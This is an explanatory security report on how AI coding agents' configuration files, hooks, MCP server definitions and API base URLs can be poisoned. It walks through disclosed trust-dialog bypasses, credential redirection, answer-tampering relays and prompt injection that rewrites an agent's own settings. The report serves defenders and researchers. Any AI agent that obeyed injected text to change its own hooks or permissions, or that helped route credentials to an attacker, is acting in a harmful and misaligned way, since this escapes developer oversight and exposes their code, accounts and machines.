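# Configuration and environment poisoning of AI coding agents

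## How coding agents are configured and who can change the settings

An AI coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's machine. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google all run in a terminal, and Cursor is a code editor with an agent built in. The developer types requests in plain language, while configuration files and environment variables determine which server receives those requests, which commands run without approval, and which other programs start alongside the agent. Configuration poisoning means changing those settings so that the agent serves an attacker. A poisoned setting can send the developer's credentials to the attacker's server or run a program with the developer's access, while the session appears normal.

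Four kinds of setting recur in the attacks. The API base URL is the address of the server to which the agent sends its model requests and credential. A hook is a command that the agent's program runs automatically when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session. An MCP server is a local program or remote service that gives the agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Environment variables are named values that a process inherits from whatever started it and passes to the programs it starts.

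### From launch to first command

When a developer clones a repository she has never used and starts Claude Code from a terminal in it, the program runs as an ordinary process under her account. It can open any file she can, unless it runs in a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on the files and network a process can reach. It inherits her shell's environment variables and reads its settings files. Because the folder is new to it, the program shows what Anthropic calls the workspace trust dialog. Her answer establishes folder trust, the recorded decision that an agent may load a folder's configuration.

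Claude Code applies some settings before the developer answers the prompt asking whether she trusts the repository. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, it applies environment variables from her own settings and her administrator's at startup. It also applies any variable it classes as safe, such as a choice of model or a time limit, regardless of which file sets it. The repository's other variables and its hooks do not take effect until she answers.

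After she accepts, but before she types a prompt, the program applies the repository's remaining variables and runs any hook attached to the `SessionStart` event, which fires whenever a session begins or resumes, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. It also starts MCP servers, though those that the repository defines normally need separate approval, and calls Git to check the repository's state.

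Then she types a request. The program sends it to the API base URL with instructions, context and her credential. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to read a file, edit one or run a command. The program first runs any hooks set to fire before tool calls, which can block the call. If no hook allows or blocks it, the program checks the call against its permission rules and, if the rules require one, shows a permission prompt (a request for approval of that one action). If the call is allowed, the program carries it out and sends the result back to the model. Codex works the same way. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a loop of calling the model and performing the actions in its output until the task ends or the user cancels it.

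The program is separate from the model, which plays no part in anything that happens before the first request. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a company that sells monitoring and security products, got code from a repository to run before the first prompt in both Codex and Claude Code. The user had already trusted the project, but the code ran without a model response or approval of a shell command. The Codex test used an MCP server in the project's settings, and the Claude Code test used a variable that changed which program ran as "git". Both tests were done on a Mac, with Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185.

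Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. AI companies train their models to recognise and refuse it, but this training doesn't protect against a hook that runs at startup, because the model hasn't yet received anything to refuse.

Automated build systems run coding agents in scripted mode, without an interactive user. In this mode, Claude Code applies the repository's variables at startup without showing a trust dialog.

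### Where a setting can live

A setting can usually be defined in several places, and each program has rules for which value it uses. User configuration is stored in the developer's home directory (written as `~` in file paths) and applies to all of their projects. Project configuration is stored in a repository and applies to everyone who uses that repository. Administrators control managed settings, which neither users nor projects can override.

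The table draws on Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* and OpenAI's manual. The Cursor file names come from *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), a catalogue by the security firm SpecterOps of the files that coding agents leave on a machine.

| Program | Place | File or source | Rank or purpose |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Managed settings | `managed-settings.json`, a device-management policy or the claude.ai console | 1 (highest) |
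| Claude Code | Command line | `--settings` | 2, for one session |
| Claude Code | One developer's file in a project | `.claude/settings.local.json` | 3 |
| Claude Code | Project configuration | `.claude/settings.json` | 4 |
| Claude Code | User configuration | `~/.claude/settings.json` | 5 |
| Claude Code | Shell environment | Exported variables | No fixed rank; the rule differs by variable |
| Gemini CLI | Command line | Arguments at launch | 1 (highest) |
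| Gemini CLI | Shell environment | Exported variables and `.env` files | 2 |
| Gemini CLI | System settings file | `/etc/gemini-cli/settings.json` on Linux | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Project configuration | `.gemini/settings.json` | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | User configuration | `~/.gemini/settings.json` | 5 |
| Gemini CLI | System defaults file | `/etc/gemini-cli/system-defaults.json` on Linux | 6 |
| Codex | Command line | Overrides at launch | One-off changes |
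| Codex | Project configuration | `.codex/config.toml` | Behaviour specific to the repository |
| Codex | User configuration | `~/.codex/config.toml` | Personal defaults |
| Cursor | User configuration | `~/.cursor/cli-config.json`, `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | Command-line settings; MCP servers |

Google (2026) introduced Antigravity CLI as the successor to Gemini CLI. On 18 June 2026, Gemini CLI stopped serving free accounts and personal subscriptions, but it remains available to companies with licences and holders of paid API keys. Antigravity CLI keeps its user settings in its own folder under `~/.gemini`.

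In both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, project configuration overrides user configuration. This is sensible for ordinary preferences, since a team wants its repository to behave the same way for everybody, but it also means that a stranger's repository, once trusted, can replace values the developer chose. Environment variables and launch arguments override Gemini CLI's system settings file, and one environment variable changes where the program looks for it, so the file does not provide managed settings in the strict sense.

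A settings file's rank matters only for settings that hold a single value. When several files define the same list, such as the commands that may run without asking, Claude Code generally combines their entries, and it treats hooks the same way. A hook in the project file runs alongside the developer's own hooks, so an attacker's hook doesn't need to be in a higher-ranked file to run.

Anthropic has responded by limiting which settings project files can change, saying that some cover things "a checked-out repository shouldn't control". Since version 2.1.251, a project file cannot set where Claude Code writes its own files. Since 2.1.257, it cannot turn on the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and since 2.1.282, it cannot turn on the export of usage data or set its destination. Older installations lack these restrictions, so what a repository can do depends on the installed version.

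### One setting with several values

The API base URL illustrates how the rules apply. Claude Code uses the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` for this address, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes it as a way to route requests through a proxy or gateway. Suppose a developer's shell exports the address of her company's old gateway, her user configuration names the new gateway, and a project file in the repository she has just cloned names a third server, which belongs to someone else. Her company has deployed no managed settings.

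At launch, Claude Code uses the new gateway from the developer's user settings, because a value in a settings file overwrites the same variable from the shell. This surprises people who expect an export in the terminal to take precedence. If she then trusts the folder, Claude Code applies the repository's variables. Project settings override user settings, so requests go to the third server, which the repository specifies. Each request includes any credential she keeps in `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` in its authentication header. In scripted mode, requests would go to the third server from the start.

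She could restore the new gateway for this one repository by naming it in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which outranks the shared file. Her company could restore it for every repository and employee with a managed value. Without either change, she can run `/status` to see the base URL and the source of the credential in use, but she would need a reason to check.

Anthropic publishes a list of variables that Claude Code ignores in project files, including those for its storage folders, sign-in tokens and the export of usage data. `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` is not on the list, but Anthropic describes the list as partial, so Claude Code may ignore it too. The documented rules suggest that Claude Code would use the third server, and a test on a particular version would show whether it does.

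### Why the settings exist

These features are all deliberate. Companies change the API base URL to route requests through gateways, which let them keep the model provider's key in one place, log use and control spending. Anthropic documents this setup and warns developers to keep the gateway's credential out of the shared project file, since everyone who clones the repository gets a copy. Gemini CLI addresses the same problem by letting a settings file refer to an environment variable by name, so a team can commit the file without including the token itself.

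Hooks automate tasks that a developer would otherwise have to remember. Anthropic suggests them for formatting files after an edit, sending a notification when the agent needs an answer, and adding context at the start of a session. Hooks are also a security control, because one that runs before each tool call can block the call. Anthropic's example blocks commands that delete whole folders. MCP servers connect the agent to other systems used for work, such as ticket trackers, databases and internal documentation.

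Shared project configuration saves each member of a team from repeating the setup. Anthropic recommends committing the configuration file so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. OpenAI advises users to configure Codex early because many apparent quality problems are "really setup issues", such as a wrong working directory or a missing tool. Removing these features would break customers' workflows, so most fixes restrict who may set a value or when it takes effect.

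### Who can write a poisoned setting

How much an attacker gains from a poisoned setting depends on what the attacker could already do. In the evidence, three different parties write poisoned settings, and they start with very different levels of access.

**Someone who can commit to the repository** may be a colleague, a contributor whose change a maintainer accepted, a thief with a maintainer's password, or a stranger who persuades the developer to clone the stranger's own repository. This person can already change the source code, tests and build scripts, which run with the developer's access as soon as she builds the project. They can also change the definition of a devcontainer (a development environment that runs in a container), which is usually stored in the repository. If the developer would have built the project on the same machine anyway, poisoned agent settings give that person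 little extra access.

Commands in agent settings can run when a developer opens a folder and accepts a dialog, whereas build scripts run when she builds the project. This difference matters most when she opens an unfamiliar repository so that the agent can explain it before she runs anything. Reviewers may also overlook some attacks because, as Datadog's researchers point out, developers tend to watch for malicious hooks and skills (packaged instructions for an agent), which are only two of the many ways to compromise an agent. A commit to `.claude/settings.json` reaches every teammate who pulls it, as well as sessions that run on that repository in Anthropic's cloud. Those sessions don't use the developer's user configuration.

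**Malicious software already running as the user** can do harm without an agent. It can read whatever the developer can read, including the files that coding agents store. According to Kramer's catalogue, Codex's `auth.json` and Claude Code's credentials file may hold login tokens, settings files may hold API keys, and transcripts may hold internal addresses and commands that contain passwords. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in the subject, but the agent makers' documentation confirms many of the file locations. The software can also edit the shell's startup file, which would let it run again in every new terminal.

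This attacker can keep access to the machine by poisoning the user configuration. A hook in `~/.claude/settings.json` runs in every project, and the developer is unlikely to be surprised, because she starts the agent herself and expects it to run commands. A changed base URL sends the attacker new requests and credentials after the original theft. Through MCP servers, the agent may also have access to company systems that the malware can't reach. Folder trust doesn't protect against this attacker, who can edit the trust decisions that Claude Code records in `~/.claude.json`, an ordinary file in the developer's home directory.

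Prompt injection can let an attacker change settings through the agent itself, even if the attacker has no access to the machine and no permission to change the repository's settings. The attacker controls some text that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a bug report or a third-party library. If the model follows instructions in that text, the attacker can do whatever the session permits without asking for approval, and whatever the developer can be persuaded to approve. In a loosely configured session, that may include running commands immediately, so the attacker doesn't need to change the settings first.

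An attacker gains more from changing the settings when a session is tightly configured. Coding agents edit files, and their settings are stored in files. Anthropic suggests that users ask Claude to write hooks for them. If an injected instruction gets a change into a settings file, a single manipulated reply has a lasting effect, because the program applies the new setting without consulting the model again. The change can take effect during the current session. Claude Code monitors its settings files and applies changes to permissions and hooks while it runs, and it loads a new project settings file even if the `.claude` folder did not exist when the session began.

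The file `.claude/settings.local.json` is especially exposed to changes by the agent. Claude Code saves an approval there when a developer answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". If Git does not track the file, Claude Code applies its approvals even before the developer trusts the folder, because it treats the file as belonging to the developer and not to the repository. This is sound protection against a malicious committer, but not against an agent that can write to the file on the developer's behalf. Protecting the file from the agent requires another control, such as a permission prompt for edits to the settings or a sandbox that makes them read-only.

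### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof of concept shows that a particular chain of attack steps worked at least once, on a specific version with specific settings. A careful demonstration states the version and settings, because they determine how widely the result applies. For example, AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, described the configuration in which its prompt injection through third-party code led Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program. A proof of concept does not show how often the attack would succeed elsewhere or whether any criminal has tried it, and the next release may block the attack entirely.

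eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports on a study that tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor with 314 prompt-injection texts, covering 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attacks. Malicious commands ran in up to 84% of attempts, though the average was lower. Such rates also depend on the models, permission settings and attack texts that the researchers chose, and models change every few months.

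Only reports from the field can show that somebody has used a technique on real targets. For example, Datadog Security Labs found a malicious skill called Clawsights in circulation, disguised as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. This proves that someone built and published the skill, but establishing how many people it harmed would require further evidence, such as server logs or reports from victims. Security companies write many of these field reports and sell protection against what they describe, so a count based on one company's own customers deserves more caution than a malicious file that others can inspect. A small number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that attacks are rare, because a poisoned setting leaves little for a victim to notice.

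A maker's documentation is the best source for file names, precedence and when settings take effect. But it describes intended behaviour, and many disclosed flaws occur because a program behaves differently, for instance by reading a setting earlier than documented. It also covers the current version, while developers may have an older one installed.

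## Disclosed flaws in how agents choose their API and tool-server addresses

Suppose an attacker has changed `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the address of his own server, and a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. Claude Code sends that server her message, the files and command output it has already collected, and her credential. If the server forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the answer, Claude Code fixes the test and she sees nothing wrong.

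The attacker can read the whole request, including source code and any password that appeared in a file or a command's output. He can also keep the credential and later make his own requests with it. If he changes the answer before returning it, he may be able to run commands on the user's machine, because a coding agent carries out the tool calls in an answer. Revoking the credential makes his copy useless, and correcting the address stops further reading and tampering. Neither step reverses the exposure of code he has already read or undoes commands that have already run.

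Encryption doesn't help, because it protects the connection to whichever server the setting names. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks that the server has a valid certificate for the address the program called. This stops someone on the same network from impersonating `api.anthropic.com`, but an attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain he owns. His server then decrypts the request on arrival. Legitimate API relays, third-party services that forward requests to model providers, also decrypt each request before sending it on over a second encrypted connection, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a relay therefore has the full text of every prompt, answer and tool call by design.

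### Requests sent before the trust dialog

Claude Code versions earlier than 2.0.65 could send a developer's API key to an attacker's server before the developer answered the trust dialog. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe finding this while studying the program's traffic. They set the base URL to a proxy on their own machine, and Claude Code sent several requests through it while the dialog was still open. The requests included the names of files in the repository and recent commit messages, and every one carried the full API key. A repository's `.claude/settings.json` could also set the base URL, so a victim only had to clone the repository and start Claude Code in it.

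The program applied the repository's settings and contacted the API before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Anthropic's fix holds back all API requests until the user answers. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December and published it on 21 January 2026 as CVE-2026-21852, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, advises people who update manually to install version 2.0.65 or later. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

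*CVE-2026-21852* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity. The access a stolen key gives could be more serious than that suggests. Anthropic's developer console groups API keys into workspaces, and uploaded files belong to the workspace, so any key in it can be used to reach files that colleagues uploaded. The API doesn't allow direct downloads of uploaded files, but it does allow downloads of files that Claude's code execution tool has created. Donenfeld and Vanunu set up a workspace with two keys, asked Claude to copy an uploaded file with that tool, then downloaded the copy and confirmed that it matched the original. A thief could also delete the team's files, fill its 100 GB of storage or spend its credit. The fixes that Donenfeld and Vanunu list don't change how workspaces share files, so a key stolen in some other way might give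 just as much access.

### What Claude Code still sent after the fix

After the fix for CVE-2026-21852, a repository could still set the API address once the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic's documentation suggested this, and Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) confirmed it by experiment. The company, which sells security products, tested six Claude Code builds ranging from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220 between 8 and 27 July 2026. All six sent the developer's credential to a custom base URL. The company published instructions that let anyone repeat the test.

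The researchers tested a committed file in an interactive session of Claude Code 2.1.220. They accepted the trust dialog in a folder whose project configuration named their own server, with no address set in the shell environment. The server received three model requests, each carrying the sign-in token that Claude Code stores when a developer logs in with `/login`. As a control, they set the address in the environment instead, and the requests went to a second server, which showed that the session worked normally either way. To check which credential was being sent, they planted a recognisable fake token, and it arrived at their server. When they removed only the file that stores the sign-in credential, no token arrived.

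Claude Code extends folder trust to subfolders and doesn't ask again when the settings change. An attacker can therefore reach users through a change that a maintainer merges into a project they already trust, without persuading them to clone a new repository.

The researchers also ran scripted mode, which has no trust dialog, in an isolated container. In a folder that Claude Code had never opened, the committed file alone redirected the sign-in token. They first saw this on build 2.1.7 and still saw it on 2.1.220. Build systems are more exposed than developers because a build system may start the agent on a contributor's proposed change before anyone has reviewed it.

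Setting an API key stopped the sign-in token from being sent in scripted mode, but the researchers could not reproduce this effect in two interactive runs. They also did not capture where the key went. Backslash warns against relying on an API key for protection.

The sign-in token carried five permissions: `user:inference`, `user:profile`, `user:file_upload`, `user:mcp_servers` and `user:sessions:claude_code`. Going by the names, a thief could run models as the developer, read her account profile, upload files and open Claude Code sessions under her identity. Backslash did not find `user:mcp_servers` in Anthropic's documentation and could not explain it. The token lacked `org:create_api_key`, which Claude Code requests at sign-in but Anthropic does not grant, so a thief could not use it to create API keys. The researchers read the permission names from the token but never used it, so they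 did not test what each permission allows.

The researchers tested the automation token, a separate credential for scripts and build systems. Anthropic's server let it list models but returned a 403 error at the endpoint for an account's API keys. Backslash recommends this token for automated work because the server enforces the limit regardless of the client's settings. The refusal alone doesn't show that the automation token is much safer to lose than the sign-in token, which can't create keys either. The researchers didn't measure how long either token lasts.

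Anthropic rated the report "Informative", reasoning that someone who can set a variable in a developer's shell already controls the developer's machine. Backslash agrees with this reasoning for shell variables. The argument is weaker for a committed file, since a contributor may control only that file. Backslash proposes that Claude Code ask before sending a credential to any non-default address, and name the destination in the prompt.

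*Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that a later release, version 2.1.251 of 28 August 2026, restricted custom request headers that set a credential or a route, in addition to limiting storage folders. These changes did not cover the base URL, and in late November 2026 Anthropic's list of environment variables still did not mark it as ignored in project settings. The list already described features of version 2.1.305, which came many releases after the last build Backslash tested, so only a new test can settle how current versions behave.

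Since version 2.1.196, Claude Code has disabled Remote Control, its feature for operating a session from another device, when the base URL points anywhere but Anthropic's own server. Version 2.1.246 fixed a leak that sent Anthropic the API keys for other companies' gateways in usage reports. After that fix, credentials go only to their own host, according to *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) by Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products. Applying the same rule to the sign-in token would stop the forwarding that Backslash found, although companies whose gateways pass that token on to Anthropic might need an exception.

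Claude Code has separate address variables for models it reaches through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's platform on Amazon Web Services. Other agents have similar settings. Backslash separately disclosed what it says is a comparable gap in Cursor, through a committed `.vscode/settings.json`. A laboratory experiment on altered answers showed that Codex and OpenCode, an open-source agent, can also send their model traffic through a relay, but it did not test whether a repository can choose the relay.

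### Redirected tool servers

An attacker who changes an MCP server's address gets a different credential, which gives access to the company system behind the server. The security company Mitiga demonstrated this with the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira and the documentation system Confluence. When a developer connects Claude Code to that server, she approves a set of permissions and Claude Code receives a token, which it attaches to every later call.

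Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) describes an attack that begins with a malicious package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The package's install script runs with the developer's access and edits `~/.claude.json`. Anthropic's documentation confirms that this file holds her sign-in session, her own MCP servers and her trust decisions. The script marks as trusted the folders where developers commonly keep their repositories. When she later clones a repository containing a `SessionStart` hook into one of those folders, Claude Code runs the hook without showing a dialog. The hook replaces Atlassian's address in `~/.claude.json` with the address of an attacker-controlled proxy. The next time Claude Code connects to Atlassian or renews the token, the token passes through the proxy. The connection still works, so she has no obvious reason to check the file.

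If she suspects a theft and replaces the token, Claude Code sends the new one through the same proxy. If she corrects the address, the hook changes it back when the next session starts. She has to remove the hook, then restore the address, and only then replace the token.

A package that can run an install script could steal the stored token directly, since Mitiga says Claude Code keeps it in the same file as plain text. Anthropic ruled the report out of scope for this reason, and Mitiga calls that position defensible. The redirection adds access that survives the usual response to a theft. Mitiga, which sells monitoring for cloud services, also argues that the theft would be hard to spot. Its researcher asked Claude to use the captured token, and Atlassian's log recorded the real user's name and an internet address belonging to Anthropic. That could mislead a company that expects such addresses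 in its logs, but one demonstration doesn't show how often a thief's activity would look the same.

### Answers changed on the way back

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode do when the server alters its answers, which neither Backslash nor Mitiga tested. They recorded models' real answers on three bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from GitHub issues. They then replayed those answers through their own relay, inserting one malicious tool call in each run. Testing 400 prepared calls on each of the three tasks took 1,200 runs per configuration.

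The relay altered answers in four ways. It replaced the model's answer with the malicious call, added the call to a genuine answer, rewrote the explanation to fit the call, or generated a new answer that blended the genuine answer with the call. None of the four agents blocked any malicious calls. The researchers replayed recorded answers, so they could attribute the result to the relay and not to chance differences between model responses.

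The stricter modes that Fu and colleagues tried did no better. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, so the program still ran a call that the model had never made. Some agents can have a model review risky actions, but those requests went through the same relay. Fu and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person answers permission prompts, so their result doesn't show how often an attentive developer would refuse such a call.

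A successful attack might not disrupt the agent's work much. In a further test with Claude Code and four different models, replacing one answer lowered the share of tasks completed by between 0.91 and 7.28 percentage points. The researchers also tried two extra safeguards, a list of approved packages and internet domains and a reviewing model that the agent reached without going through the relay. Each blocked some malicious calls but missed many, and also blocked legitimate calls.

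### How commercial relays behave

Many developers choose a relay themselves because it is cheaper than the official API or works in countries that the model provider doesn't serve. Studies of these services show how operators use the access this gives them.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays bought from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into answers. Two relays used triggers to evade detection, such as waiting for certain conditions before attacking. Seventeen touched the researchers' decoy Amazon cloud credentials, and one used the researchers' private key to take cryptocurrency.

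The same researchers set up weakly secured decoys to see whether a harmless relay could expose its customers. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens (the units of text that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running autonomously, without asking for approval, so a malicious tool call would probably have run at once, as it did in the experiment by Fu and colleagues.

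Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions when they tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They sent ordinary requests for code and setup instructions in two rounds and screened 3,332 responses. If the responses were independent, this would put the rate of detectable insertions below 0.09% with 95% confidence, but repeated requests to the same few services are not independent. Their sample also differed from that of Liu and colleagues in leaving out services that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface. The test requests contained no credentials and ran no tools, so they would have missed an operator who attacks only long agent sessions or only customers with something worth stealing.

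The relays in that study did misbehave in other ways. Four returned tool calls although the request had turned tools off, which could matter to an agent that relies on the server to respect the restriction. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and none repeated the behaviour in the second round. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They may have added hidden instructions or merely inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, which charged for the extra tokens.

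A relay may also supply a different model from the one it sells. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for code in which researchers had replaced the official base URL. They identified 17 unofficial services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, and audited three of them in depth. They compared the style of answers from 24 endpoints, each offering one model, with that of known models, and 11 endpoints (45.83%) failed the check. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. A failed check is consistent with a substituted model but doesn't prove one, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. Anyone who runs the code from these papers unchanged sends requests to the same unofficial servers, even though nobody intended an attack.

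Choosing a reputable relay reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because that relay may use others. Crosley points out in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the agent's settings determine only the first server in the chain. If the model provider signed each answer, the agent could check that a tool call came from the model, however many servers it had passed through. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offered such signatures. Signatures could also protect against a poisoned base URL if the agent refused unsigned answers and a project file could not turn the check off. They would not stop the server from reading the request or keeping the credential.

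## Disclosed flaws in hooks and tool servers that start with a project

An attacker who redirects an agent's model traffic can run a program only by inserting a tool call into the model's response. Hooks and local MCP servers are more direct, because each is a setting that can name a program for the agent to start. Between July 2025 and September 2026, researchers reported several cases where a coding agent started such a program before the developer had agreed to anything, or after the developer had agreed only to trust a folder.

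### How a hook runs

A hook definition in Claude Code combines an event, a matcher that narrows the event, and usually a shell command to run when both apply. Anthropic's example is a hook that stops the agent from deleting folders. When the model calls the shell tool, the `PreToolUse` event fires. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher, `Bash`, and then checks an optional condition, here whether the command uses `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. If both fit, Claude Code runs the hook's script with the proposed command as input. The script finds a forced deletion of a whole folder and returns a refusal, so Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

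The model doesn't control whether the hook runs. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* presents this as the purpose of the feature, since some actions should happen every time and not only when a model chooses them. A `SessionStart` hook doesn't need a tool call. Its matcher only distinguishes how the session began, such as new or resumed, and a hook without a matcher runs however the session began.

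The command runs with the developer's own permissions, as Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains, and Claude Code shows no permission prompt first.

A hook can also weaken the controls on the rest of the session. A `PermissionRequest` hook can answer permission prompts for the developer, and Anthropic warns that a matcher covering every tool would approve all of them, including file writes and shell commands. Text printed by a `SessionStart` hook enters the model's context, so an attacker could use it for prompt injection. If a hook specifies a web address instead of a command, Claude Code sends the details of each event to that address.

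### Why a tool server starts before anyone uses it

A remote MCP server already runs on another machine, and the agent connects to it over the web. A local server is a program that the agent starts on the developer's machine and communicates with through standard input and output. The agent has to start a local server to get its list of tools, so Claude Code starts the configured servers when a session opens, even if the model never calls any of their tools.

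A local MCP server is defined in the settings as a command with arguments, and nothing guarantees that the command starts a real MCP server. In their tests of Claude Code, Donenfeld and Vanunu used a command that opened the Calculator application. An agent would find that there were no tools only after the command had run, so permission prompts for tool calls come too late to prevent this.

### Check Point's findings in Claude Code

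Donenfeld and Vanunu first tested hooks, several months before they found the flaw in the API base URL. They edited a repository's `.claude/settings.json` to include a `SessionStart` hook that would open the Calculator, then started Claude Code in the folder. The dialog for confirming that they trusted the files included a notice that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Because Claude Code normally requires approval before it runs a shell command, they expected another prompt for the hook, but the Calculator opened as soon as they chose "Yes, proceed". They then used the same method to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

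They reported this on 21 July 2025. Anthropic completed its fix on 26 August and published an advisory on 29 August. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), version 1.0.87 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

Anthropic changed the warning but not the behaviour of hooks. The new dialog made clear that accepting it lets Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. It protects developers only if they read the text and can judge the repository. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the clearer wording would make it much harder to persuade a user to accept a malicious project, but they didn't test this on users. The advisory has no CVE number, so an organisation that tracks flaws only by CVE would miss this one.

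The improved dialog also warned that commands in `.mcp.json`, the file that lists a repository's MCP servers, might run. The researchers therefore looked for a way to run those commands without any answer from the user, and found two settings that allowed it. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server the project defines, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves servers by name. Both exist so that team members don't each have to approve the same tools. Claude Code accepted these settings from the repository's own settings file, so whoever defined a server could also approve it. When the researchers started Claude Code, the Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it.

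Check Point reported the bypass on 3 September 2025, Anthropic fixed it on 22 September, and its catalogue entry, CVE-2025-59536, followed on 3 October. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first safe version and gives a severity score of 8.7. Since the fix, Claude Code does not start a project's servers until the user approves them, even when the repository's settings approve them in advance. Check Point published its full account of both findings on 25 February 2026, after installations that update automatically had received the fixes.

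### Later ways around the trust dialog

Claude Code continued to run some repository commands before it showed the trust dialog. Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, describes the problem in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*. The program was already reading the repository's settings file at that stage, and two kinds of entry in the file could run a command. `apiKeyHelper` names a script that supplies the developer's API key, and Claude Code ran it at startup. A hook could also run before the dialog. Nizry's example used `SubagentStop`, an event that normally occurs when a subagent, a helper that does part of the main agent's task, finishes its work.

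Anthropic had patched both by 16 December 2025, less than three months after the September fix for CVE-2025-59536. Nizry recommends version 2.0.71 or later. Every piece of startup code has to wait for the user's answer before running anything from a repository, and the September fix covered only the code that starts MCP servers.

A flaw published in April 2026 let a malicious repository bypass the dialog. Git lets a developer keep several working folders, called worktrees, for one repository, and a file named `commondir` in each worktree's Git data points back to the shared repository. Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder belonged to a project the developer had already trusted. According to NVD, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 didn't check the file's contents. A malicious repository could include a forged `commondir` pointing to a trusted location, and Claude Code would run the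 repository's hooks without showing the dialog. The attacker needed the path of a folder the victim had trusted, which makes the attack harder to use against strangers. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, gives it a severity score of 7.7.

OpenAI's Codex had a similar flaw. Isabel Mill and Oded Vanunu of Check Point found that it could run commands from configuration files inside a project, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection flaw in OpenAI Codex CLI enables silent remote code execution*. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0.

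### Codex's unreviewed tool server

By the summer of 2026, Codex would run a repository's hook only after the developer had trusted the folder and then reviewed the hook's exact definition. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), published in August, describes an attempt to get the same result as a hook without declaring one.

The researchers defined a local MCP server in the repository's `.codex/config.toml`, which can set the program to start, its arguments, its working directory and its environment variables. When they opened the trusted project, Codex started the program before the first prompt, without the review it requires for hooks. Hooks and server definitions can both run any program as the developer, so an attacker can avoid the hook review by writing a server definition instead.

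The researchers had accepted folder trust in this test, so it did not bypass that check as the early-start flaws in Claude Code did. Whether the result counts as a flaw depends on what accepting trust should allow. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to open only repositories they trust. Datadog Security Labs replies that developers often can't tell whether a repository is trustworthy, and recommends treating the decision to trust one like permission to run the project's setup script. Datadog is developing a product that detects such attacks, but it published the configuration it used, so others can repeat the test.

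### Amazon Q's automatic tool servers

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's AI coding assistant, which developers install as a plugin for their code editor. *MCP Auto-Execution*, by the cloud security vendor Wiz, reports that the version for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code loaded MCP servers from a repository's `.amazonq/mcp.json` without asking the developer, who only had to open the folder and activate the assistant.

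Amazon Q also passed its entire environment to every server it started, including the credentials that developers who work with cloud services often keep in environment variables. In Wiz's demonstration, the server's command used the developer's active Amazon Web Services (AWS) session to look up the developer's identity, then sent the result to an outside address. The lookup returned no secrets, but it showed that a program chosen by the repository could act in the developer's AWS account. The damage it could do would depend on the developer's permissions in that account.

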